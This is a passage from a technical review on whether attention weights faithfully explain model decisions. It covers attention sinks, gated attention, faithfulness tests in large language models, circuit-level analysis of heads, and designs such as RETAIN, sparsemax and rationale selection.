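Going any further in either direction would make a weight negative. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they can normally change somewhat, and here they can change enough to move the largest weight from the first token to the second. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the first weight could vary only between 0.96 and about 0.99. Non-uniqueness is therefore a serious objection to maps with spread-out weights but a weak one to maps with one dominant weight.

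### Which alternatives a head could compute

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues objected in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) that this argument covers only the weighted sum, not how the head computes the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to the separate searches in recurrent classifiers.

The objection has some force. In a head of the usual size, the query has 64 components. If the keys stay the same, those 64 numbers determine all 512 weights, so the head can't produce most conceivable rows of weights. The output also has 64 components, so a small change to the query will generally change the output. The 447 free directions exist mathematically, but the head usually can't move along them by changing its query alone.

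Bhardwaj and colleagues considered all the tokens' weights together and let both queries and keys vary. The table of scores for every pair of tokens then has a rank of at most 64, so at most 64 of its rows are independent and the rest are combinations of those. For each film review of 66 to 128 tokens, the researchers constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights and calculated the scores that would produce each set. Every alternative needed a table of higher rank than the head could produce.

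This does not show that the original weights are unique. Bhardwaj and colleagues built the alternatives from random combinations, and a random table almost always has the highest possible rank, so their method was unlikely to find an alternative the head could compute, even if many exist. They accept that the weights can still be non-unique, but they showed that an alternative may satisfy the equations even though the head could never compute it.

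They also tried value vectors of 512 components, which should make the weights unique for texts of up to 512 tokens. In practice the weights were unique only up to about 380 tokens, probably because words that occur together tend to have similar vectors. The larger vectors did not make their one-layer classifiers less accurate overall, so making weights unique need not reduce accuracy on simple tasks. But unique weights can still mislead, because a token with a large weight can have a value vector that is short or points against the decision.

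Brunner and colleagues proposed a different remedy, effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In the three-token example, this turns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into roughly 0.09, 0.18 and 0.36. The output is still 1.9, but the tokens now rank in the opposite order. When they applied the method to BERT, the peak of attention to separators in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths. Effective attention is identical to the ordinary weights for texts with fewer than 64 tokens, whereas vector lengths matter in short texts too.

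But effective attention is hard to interpret. The new weights don't have to sum to one, and some can be negative. They are the weights with the smallest sum of squares that would give the same output, and the head did not use them. In the example, any original weights with an output of 1.9 would lead to the same three numbers. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that keeps the weights a probability distribution, so they sum to one and none are negative, but they are still not the weights the head used.

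### Attention sinks

The separators in BERT are an early example of what researchers now call an attention sink, a token that receives much of the weight but adds little to the output. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues came across it in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) while trying to save memory in long conversations. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones.

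Llama-2-13B predicted text badly when it kept only the most recent tokens. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On a book of 65,000 tokens, the model's perplexity was 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

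Xiao and colleagues attribute the attention sink to the requirement that softmax weights sum to one, which leaves a head with surplus weight when no token matches its query. The first token is a convenient place for the surplus because every later token can attend to it.

A token that adds almost nothing to the sum can be indispensable because its large weight keeps the contributions of the other tokens small. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and each of 20 other tokens a score of 0. The first token gets 88% of the weight, and each of the others gets about 0.6%. If the first token is a sink with a value vector of zero, the output is the average of the other 20 vectors multiplied by 0.12. Deleting the sink raises each of the other weights to 5%, which makes the output more than eight times as large.

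A sink can therefore have a large weight, a negligible contribution to the sum and a very high leave-one-out importance. All three figures are correct, but none of them means that the first word was a reason for the model's answer.

### When sinks form

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted how many heads have a sink. They fed models 64 tokens at a time and counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the weight on average. Equal weights on all available tokens would give the first token about 7%. The table shows the percentage of heads that passed the 30% threshold.

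| Model | Normal text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Most heads have a sink even when the text is meaningless, which is strong evidence that these weights do not measure the relevance of the first word. Repeating a single token removes the sink in the three newer models, because every position then has the same vector as the first and the weight spreads across them all. Training the models further as chat assistants made little difference, except in Mistral-7B, where the share of heads with a sink fell to 88.3%.

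Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B were much shorter than those of other tokens, which is why the token adds so little to the output despite its large weight. Its keys were also short, but it received high scores because they pointed in nearly the same direction as the later tokens' queries.

They also trained small models of about 60 million parameters to see when sinks form. The sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step run and grew stronger as training continued. Models trained on too little data had none. When the training allowed the first few tokens to attend to one another, the sink could appear on any of them, not just the first.

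The softmax explanation has good support. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight separately, so the weights need not sum to one. They found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a model with softmax attention needs a sink to solve one kind of task, in which it must gather information from the text when it reaches a trigger token and output zero everywhere else. A model that replaces negative scores with zero and does not rescale the weights can solve the same task without a sink.

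An experiment by Xiao and colleagues suggests that the need to put surplus weight somewhere is only part of the explanation. They trained a model with an extra 1 in the softmax denominator, which works like a permanent additional token with a score of zero and a value vector of zeros. This should have given every head a place for its surplus weight, but the model still relied partly on the first tokens. A model trained with a learned token at the start of every text needed only that token. This may be because the permanent token's score is fixed, whereas a head can learn to raise or lower the learned token's score.

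Not all models produce sinks in the same way. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to a particular combination of components and notes that other models have sinks without one or another of them. The constraint on the weights explains why a sink is useful to a head, but not how a given network makes one. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports sinks in models that process images and in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts.

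### Replacing the sink with a gate

If the sink has a weight of s and a value vector of almost zero, the head's output is

(1 − s) × the weighted average of all the other value vectors

The sink's weight therefore controls how much the head passes on from the text. At s = 0.2 the head passes on most of what it has gathered, and at s = 0.99 it passes on almost nothing. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the sink as an implicit gate for this reason.

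Leaving the first token out of an attention map can make the map misleading. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token, 0.04 on "not" and 0.01 on "good". If someone drops the first token and rescales the other weights, "not" gets 0.8 and "good" gets 0.2. The head then appears to concentrate on the negation, even though it has almost no output.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues instead added a gate that multiplies the weighted sum by numbers the network computes from the current token. Many of these numbers are close to zero, so a head can output almost nothing without putting its weight on a useless token. The models they trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink.

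The gate has to respond to the context to eliminate sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) compared several designs and found that gates computed from the current vector eliminated sinks, whether there was one gate for the whole head or one for each component. Fixed gates and gates that depended only on a token's identity or position did not. This is good evidence that sinks act as gates, adjusting each head to the text the model has processed so far. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, report that the gate also weakens the gradients that pass through sink tokens during training, so it may prevent sinks from building up as well as making them unnecessary.

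Attention maps from a gated model look cleaner because the weight no longer concentrates on the first token, but they are not necessarily better explanations. In an ordinary model, a very large weight on the first token indicates that the head is doing little. In a gated model, that information is in the gate, which the map does not show, so a head can put 0.9 of its weight on "not" and add nothing to the output because its gate is closed.

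## Attention weights as evidence in current language models

A large language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token every attention head computes a fresh set of weights over the preceding text. The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 in total. If it writes a 100-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt, it computes about 67 million weights on the prompt alone, while a heat map of that prompt can show only 1,000 numbers, one per token.

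### One score per token

The simplest way to get a single score for a prompt token is to average its attention weights over all heads and layers, then over all the tokens of the answer. Researchers usually score a sentence by adding the scores of its tokens.

The average counts every head equally. Suppose ten of the 672 heads find the number "21" in the prompt and copy it into the answer. Each gives it a weight of 0.9, while the other heads give it 0.001, so its average weight is about 0.014. A comma that gets 0.02 from every head will look more important, even if no head takes anything useful from it. Attention sinks make this worse because they can give the first token the highest average in the prompt.

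### Comparing the highlighted words with random ones

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested averaged attention weights in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models classified English texts from four data sets: short film-review sentences (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that justify each answer) and news articles (AG News). For each text, the researchers kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and measured how well this preserved the model's original prediction.

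In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and an empty text a score of 0.50. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, the score is 0.72. The share of the prediction that survives is therefore

(0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79

This number means little by itself, because other pairs of words might do just as well. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeated the calculation with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random selections that the explanation beats, so a useless explanation should score about 50%. In the example, it beats 46 of the 50, a win rate of 92%.

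They also tested two ways of handling the remaining words. One version of the test deleted them, and the other replaced them with words from other texts in the same data set, leaving out words that obviously indicate a class. Replacement keeps the text at its normal length, but the result can be just as odd, such as "gorgeous a seductive an" in the example. With replacement, the win rate falls to 68%.

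The table gives the win rates for attention, first with deletion and then with replacement.

| Model (billions of parameters) | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5) | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 (2.6) | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
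| Mistral (7) | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| DeepSeek (7) | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |

On average, the most heavily weighted words beat a random selection 64% of the time with deletion and 62% with replacement. That is better than chance, but not good enough to trust any particular heat map. The results also vary widely between models and data sets. On film reviews, attention in Qwen 2.5 beat almost every random selection, while attention in GPT-2 did worse than chance.

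Deletion and replacement tests can give opposite results. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention has a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6%, worse than random, with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and in 5 of the 28 combinations of model and data set, only one of the two tests exceeded that threshold. They recommend running both tests and treating a disagreement as real uncertainty about the explanation. This seems sensible because neither kind of altered text resembles what the models normally read.

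Gradients did worse than attention in most cases. With deletion, attention had the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 combinations. Gradients did worse than random in 14 combinations, and attention did in 4. Gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a". But gradients also had the highest win rate in the study, 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI with deletion (90.1% with replacement). For Llama 3.2 on the same data, gradients had a win rate of about 83% in both tests, so they were the more dependable method there.

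Serrano and Smith found that gradients ranked items better than attention did, but they used gradients for the attention weights rather than for the input words. The better method evidently depends on the model and on what the gradient measures.

The win rate for attention also depended on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on SST-2, it ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five wordings of the same question. One wording on e-SNLI gave 95.5%, although GPT-2 answered only 31% of those questions correctly, no better than guessing among three options. An explanation can be faithful to a model that is not doing the task, so a high win rate is not evidence that the model's reasons are good.

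For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty also compared the win rates with human judgement, by measuring how much the top 20% of tokens overlapped with the words people had marked in e-SNLI. The overlap had practically no correlation with attention's win rate (0.016 to 0.033). With 350 to 460 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation, and they tested only one data set. Still, the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people's approval of an explanation cannot establish that it is faithful.

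### Changing the weights

Another way to test the weights is to change them and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Dangal and Shakya tried this in four models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). They started from the idea that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) help a model carry information forward from earlier text. If these tokens are useful because of the attention they receive, giving them more attention should help.

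Researchers added a bonus of up to 2 to the score of every function token, in every head, before softmax. With the largest bonus, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in the smaller of two Llama 3.2 models (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). These percentages are relative to small starting weights, not shares of total attention.

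The increase is much smaller than expected. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without one, so a head that gave function tokens 30% of its weight would now give them 76%. The starting value for OPT-1.3B also equals the average weight on all tokens five positions back, so the check may have included tokens that received no bonus.

The extra attention did not improve performance overall. Dangal and Shakya found no significant effect in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model. The larger Llama model did up to 5 percentage points worse, but they ran that test only twice. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model is doing but does not control it, and that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors.

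That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. It is unclear what the percentage points measure, because the paper uses "degradation" for both the fall in attention weight with distance and worse predictions. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that their check on the weights covered only a distance of five tokens, while many of their results concern much longer distances. They also gave the same bonus to every head, so harm in some heads could have cancelled out any benefit in a few others.

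Dangal and Shakya tested the models' memory separately. Each text contained four similar facts about people with invented names, and the researchers checked whether the model ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. When the right fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5%. Attention falls more steeply with distance in the Llama model, so its worse memory is what one would predict from attention. Dangal and Shakya cite the same steeper fall to argue that the result is the opposite of what attention would predict.

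Comparing distances within each model gives a better argument. As the fact moved from 10 to 80 tokens back, success rose from 36.0% to 84.0% in OPT-1.3B and from 35.5% to 58.5% in the Llama model, while the average weight fell by 70% and 81%, respectively. A model may therefore use distant text well even when its average weight on that text is low, perhaps because a few heads retrieve it. Even this evidence is not conclusive, because moving the fact also changed the spacing between the facts.

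### Learning which heads to trust

If only some heads are informative, a weighted combination should do better than an average. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates the differences between heads with a report on an American football game. Asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal, the model Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards and listed all three of his field goals. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the numbers 27, 21 and 25 in the report, while two heads in other layers gave high weights to apparently unrelated parts of the text.

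Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head. The score of a token is

score = θ₁ × (its weight in head 1) + θ₂ × (its weight in head 2) + …

Suppose one head gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and "Texans" 0.1, while another gives "21" 0.1 and "Texans" 0.7. A plain average of the two heads puts "Texans" first, by 0.40 to 0.35. Weighting the heads by coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1 instead puts "21" first, by 0.55 to 0.16.

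To learn the coefficients, the researchers used removal tests on 2,000 training examples:

1. The model writes an answer, and the program records its attention weights.
2. The program hides a random half or so of the source tokens from every head in every layer, and records how probable the original answer is now. It does this 32 times per example.
3. For each of these trials, it adds up the scores of the tokens that remained visible. It then adjusts the coefficients so that these totals correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities (converted to log-odds).

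The coefficients then stay fixed. To explain a new answer, the program only has to combine weights that the model has computed anyway.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They measured how much an answer's probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing sources at random. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as a method that runs a new set of removal tests for every answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

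Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, each explanation takes less than half the time of a single run, while the method with separate removal tests needs at least 32 runs per answer for similar accuracy. AT2 therefore requires less computation in total after about 2,000 explanations. On questions that require information from two passages among many, keeping only the passages with the highest scores and having the model answer again also improved its answers.

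This is good evidence that attention weights in language models carry information about which parts of a text matter, and that averaging them loses much of it. But the accuracy of an AT2 heat map comes from removal tests as well as attention. A head can get a large coefficient because its weights happen to match what other heads use, so the coefficients do not show which heads produced the answer. Like rollout, AT2 cannot represent words that matter only in combination.

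*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it describes each image region by 1,152 average weights, one per head, and uses them to predict what would happen if the model could not attend to that region. The predictor learns only from cases the model answered correctly, so it may be less reliable for wrong answers, which are often the ones people most want explained.

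### Tracing influence through the generated text

A model that reasons in writing uses its own earlier sentences as well as the prompt. AT2 can give one of these sentences a high score without showing which parts of the prompt that sentence came from. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with a graph that links each generated sentence to everything before it. The links into a sentence have nonnegative weights that sum to one.

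For example, suppose a prompt contains facts A and B. The model first writes an intermediate step, which depends 80% on A and 20% on B. Its final answer depends 70% on this step, 10% directly on A and 20% directly on B. Counting only the direct links makes B look twice as important as A. Following the links through the intermediate step gives

A: 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.66

B: 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.34

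The calculation resembles attention rollout, except that it follows influence from sentence to sentence instead of layer to layer. The links can come from any method that scores earlier text. Walker and Ewetz tried five methods, and only one uses attention, multiplying the attention weights by integrated gradients.

The graphs were tested by replacing prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring one, and measuring how quickly the original output became improbable. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 500 questions that take several steps to answer. Lower numbers are better.

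| Source of the links | Direct influence only | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time | 0.341 | 0.307 |

The graph improved the results of all five methods in every test of this kind on the four main models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, though some of the gains were tiny. Adding attention to integrated gradients made almost no difference. Replacing sentences worked much better than either, partly because the test consists of replacing sentences. In a smaller check on a 14-billion-parameter model, the graph barely helped the method that uses attention (0.335 to 0.332) but clearly helped sentence replacement (0.179 to 0.139).

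These results support tracing influence through intermediate text, but they provide little evidence for using attention weights to do it. Walker and Ewetz did not compare their method with AT2, and the two could probably be combined, with AT2 supplying the links. The graph sets negative influences to zero, so it cannot show that a sentence in the prompt made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative values, but the calculation became unstable.

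### Where a head reads and what it writes

All of these methods predict or measure which text matters. To find out why a head attends to a token and what it takes from it, interpretability researchers split the head's calculation in two. Let x be the vector of the token being processed and y the vector of an earlier token. The head computes

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y)

written output = weight × W_O W_V y

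The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, form what researchers call the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head reads. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, form the output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head writes into the current token's vector. Because the two circuits use different matrices, the property that makes a head attend to a position can be quite different from the information the head takes from it.

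Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. In a poem, the head attended strongly from the end of the word "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit had matched the vowel sound of "gleam" with a line break that followed a similar sound. Its OV circuit then copied the line break, which made the model more likely to end the line there. An attention map shows the link between "gleam" and the line break, but not that the rhyme produced it.

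Another link, in a text about a trip to Zambia, looked like a mistake because a head processing "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" put a weight of 0.87 on the unrelated word "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian organisation, and had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". The later head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

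This is the same mixing that made "good" carry the meaning of "not" in the recurrent networks. Rollout could have shown that information passed from "chikumbuso" to "a", but not that the information was about Zambia or why the later head responded to it.

A single head can also perform several unrelated functions. One early head in the same model links the two parts of years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". It also links the parts of long words, and links line breaks to earlier ones to help keep track of line length. A large weight from this head therefore means something different in each case. This also limits AT2, which gives each head the same coefficient in every text.

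### Which features produced a weight

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed the method behind these explanations. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each of the model's vectors as a sum of features. A feature is a direction in the vector space that tends to be active for a recognisable property, such as "the name of an aunt or uncle". A head's score is a product of two vectors, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over all pairs of one query feature and one key feature. Each pair contributes

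(strength of the query feature) × (strength of the key feature) × (how well this head matches them)

The remaining terms come from constants and from whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

One example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. An attention map would show that the heads responsible attended to option B, but it would explain little about how the model arrived at the answer. The feature pairs show that these heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The model had therefore marked option B as correct before these heads attended to it.

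For example, suppose the "correct answer" feature has a strength of 2 at option B and 0 at the other two options. The query has a strength of 3 on "about to answer a multiple-choice question", and the match between the two features is 0.5. The query also has a constant part with a strength of 1, and its match with "correct answer" is 0.4. B's score is then 3 × 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 × 0.4 = 3.8. If the other two options score 0, B gets 96% of the weight.

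Kamath and colleagues tested such explanations by changing the features. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only from the calculation of the attention scores in a selected group of about 3–10% of the heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This is much stronger evidence than a sensible-looking attention map, because changing the supposed reason for the attention changed the prediction accordingly.

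Changing the weights of a few heads can appear to have no effect. Kamath and colleagues had to alter many, probably because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, altering fewer than half as many was enough. A test that leaves the other heads free to compensate can therefore underestimate what a head normally does.

The method explains the scores, but each weight also depends on the competing positions. If another option in the example also scored 3.8, the weight of B would fall from 96% to about 49%. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important competing positions. Their method can also miss the effect of word positions, because many models add information about position only when they compute the scores.

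Explaining individual cases also doesn't necessarily reveal the general rule. The feature pairs for the head that handles years suggested that it works for all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in turn, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Other researchers are trying to split up the scores without relying on a sparse autoencoder in the same way. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify the simple signals that earlier parts of a model write into a token and that cause a later head to attend to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides a head's scores among the features it finds and reports how much of each score they leave unexplained. The unexplained share is useful to know because a list of recognisable features can look complete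 even when it accounts for only part of the score.

### What is unknown about larger systems

Most of this evidence comes from small models. Dangal and Shakya used none above 3.2 billion parameters. Basu and Chakraborty stopped at 8 billion, as did Cohen-Wang and colleagues, while Walker and Ewetz went up to 14 billion in a single check. The texts were often short too, and the first two studies limited them to 512 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial system, but Anthropic has not published its size, and the findings about it concern selected heads and prompts.

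The results show no trend with size that could be extended to the largest systems. Attention had higher win rates on film reviews in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 8-billion-parameter one, with both deletion and replacement. But only the smaller model had been trained to follow instructions, so the difference may have nothing to do with size. A larger model usually has more heads, which could make a plain average across them less informative while giving a method like AT2 more heads to choose from. Both possibilities need to be tested experimentally.

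Outsiders cannot run those experiments on a closed model, because its developer does not release the attention weights. Basu and Chakraborty therefore used a different test for three such models. They removed steps from the model's written reasoning, asked for a new answer, and computed a score between 0 and 1 for how much the answer depended on the steps. On school mathematics problems, one model answered 93% correctly and scored 0.86, while another answered 95% correctly and scored 0.01. These results are preliminary, and they concern the models' written reasoning, not their attention weights.

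## Models designed so that their weights explain more

Most of the methods so far try to explain networks that are already trained. Researchers have also designed networks in which it is easier to calculate what each input adds to a decision. Diversity training and tying reduced the mixing in recurrent encoders, but a designer can also keep the recurrent encoder out of the weighted sum.

### RETAIN

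*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes a network for medical records designed so that its weights explain more. The network reads a patient's visits, each a list of codes for diagnoses, medicines and procedures, and predicts whether the patient will develop heart failure. Each code has a learned embedding, and a visit's vector is the sum of its codes' embeddings, so it contains nothing from other visits. Two recurrent networks then compute the weights. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a recurrent encoder produces the vectors and a small extra network weights them.

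One of them gives each visit a single weight α, using softmax. The other gives each visit a list of numbers β between −1 and 1, one for each component of the visit's vector. RETAIN multiplies each component by its own β and the whole vector by α, adds up the visits, and passes the sum to a linear output layer. Everything after the weights is linear, so the score divides exactly into one contribution per code:

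contribution of a code = α × w · (β ⊙ v)

Here v is the code's embedding, w is the vector of the output layer, and ⊙ multiplies matching components. The contributions and a constant add up to the score, which the network converts into a probability.

Suppose w is (2, 1) and the constant is −3. An earlier visit has α = 0.25 and β = (0.4, 0.2), and a recent one has α = 0.75 and β = (0.8, −0.6).

| Visit | Code | v | β ⊙ v | w · (β ⊙ v) | Contribution |
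|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Skin disorder | (0.5, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| Recent | Irregular heartbeat | (2, 1) | (1.6, −0.6) | 2.6 | +1.95 |
| Recent | Anticoagulant | (0.5, 2) | (0.4, −1.2) | −0.4 | −0.30 |

The score is 1.80 − 3 = −1.20, which gives a probability of 23%. A map of α alone would show both recent codes with equal brightness, although one raises the risk and the other lowers it.

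Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without, using 18 months of records from one American health system. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. RETAIN scored 0.8705 and an ordinary recurrent network 0.8706, with an uncertainty of about 0.008 on each, so the simpler vectors did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task. Logistic regression on counts of the codes scored 0.7900.

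They also examined one patient who had skin problems for some time and then developed heart symptoms. The heart codes contributed a lot to the predicted risk of 24.7%, while the skin codes contributed little. When the researchers reversed the order of the visits, the risk fell to 9.0%, so RETAIN uses the order, which a count of codes ignores.

Adding two medicines for irregular heartbeat to the record lowered the predicted risk to 21.7%. The medicines had negative contributions themselves and also reduced the contributions of irregular heartbeat and heart valve disease at the last visit. The formula leaves out this second effect because it holds α and β fixed. In the invented example, suppose β for the recent visit would have been (0.9, −0.4) without the anticoagulant. Removing the medicine would then raise the score by 0.75, although its contribution was only −0.30.

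The contributions therefore show exactly what went into the sum, but they don't explain how the weights arose. The two recurrent networks read the visits from latest to earliest, so a visit's α and β depend on everything that happened after it. A recent visit could contribute almost nothing to the sum and still determine how much an old diagnosis counts. Choi and colleagues compare the reverse order to how a doctor looks through a patient's record, but this similarity isn't evidence that the weights reflect a doctor's reasoning.

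### Weights of exactly zero

RETAIN's attention over visits normally uses softmax, which gives every visit some weight. Choi and colleagues mention that sparsemax could replace it. Sparsemax finds the non-negative weights that sum to one and are closest to the raw scores in squared distance. It does this by subtracting the same threshold from every score and replacing negative results with zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one.

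For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.5:

| Score | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 |

A vector with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum, however long it is. But the word at that position can still affect the sum through other vectors. In "it was not good", sparsemax could give the vector at "not" a weight of zero while the vector at "good" still encoded the negation.

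In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this concern on IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups with recurrent networks and transformers. They measured how evenly the words of the text influence each encoded input, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). On IMDB, the average was 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax in the recurrent networks, and 0.76 and 0.72 in the transformers. So although sparse attention picked out a few encoded inputs, each still depended on many words.

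They then varied the degree of sparsity on IMDB and found that sparser weights agreed less with gradient-based and leave-one-out importance. They suspect that a network trained with sparse attention spreads the information about a word over more of the vectors. That may be right, but they measured agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which is also lowered by the ties that sparse weights create. If only 5 of 100 words have nonzero weight, the other 95 are tied. Tau-b then cannot exceed about 0.31 against a ranking without ties, even if the weights order the five words perfectly and place them above all the others. Some of the decline may come from these ties.

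Meister and colleagues also report negative correlations, from −0.41 to −0.94, between the sparsity of attention and how widely the influence on the output is spread over the words. They take this to mean that the influence spreads out as attention becomes sparser, but a negative correlation means that it becomes more concentrated. Either the sign or the interpretation must be wrong, so this result supports neither side.

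They conclude that nobody should assume, without further evidence, that sparse attention is easier to interpret, and this still follows from the first measurement. They also mention that Treviso and Martins (2020) found sparsity helped on a different test.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) also uses sparsity, but to make calculations easier to trace through a network. The researchers trained existing language models further with a penalty on attention connections, while limiting how much the models' predictions could worsen. Afterwards, a small number of heads and connections performed most of the computation for a given task, so there was less to trace. This is useful even if no single attention map identifies the important words. The researchers recommend checking sparsity together with performance and tests of interpretability, which is sensible given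 what Meister and colleagues found.

### Selecting the words first

A more drastic design removes most of the words before the text reaches the network that makes the decision. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network with two parts, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole text and marks each word to keep or drop. The predictor makes the decision using only the kept words, called the rationale. Training rewards short rationales that lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text, and it needs no labels showing which words to keep.

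This design gives the predictor no summary of the discarded text, unlike the captioning network with hard attention, where the decoder's starting state contained information from the whole image. The predictor also receives the words themselves instead of encodings that may already carry information from neighbouring words. The survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that Lei and colleagues came close to full-text performance, in most cases using no more than 30% of the text.

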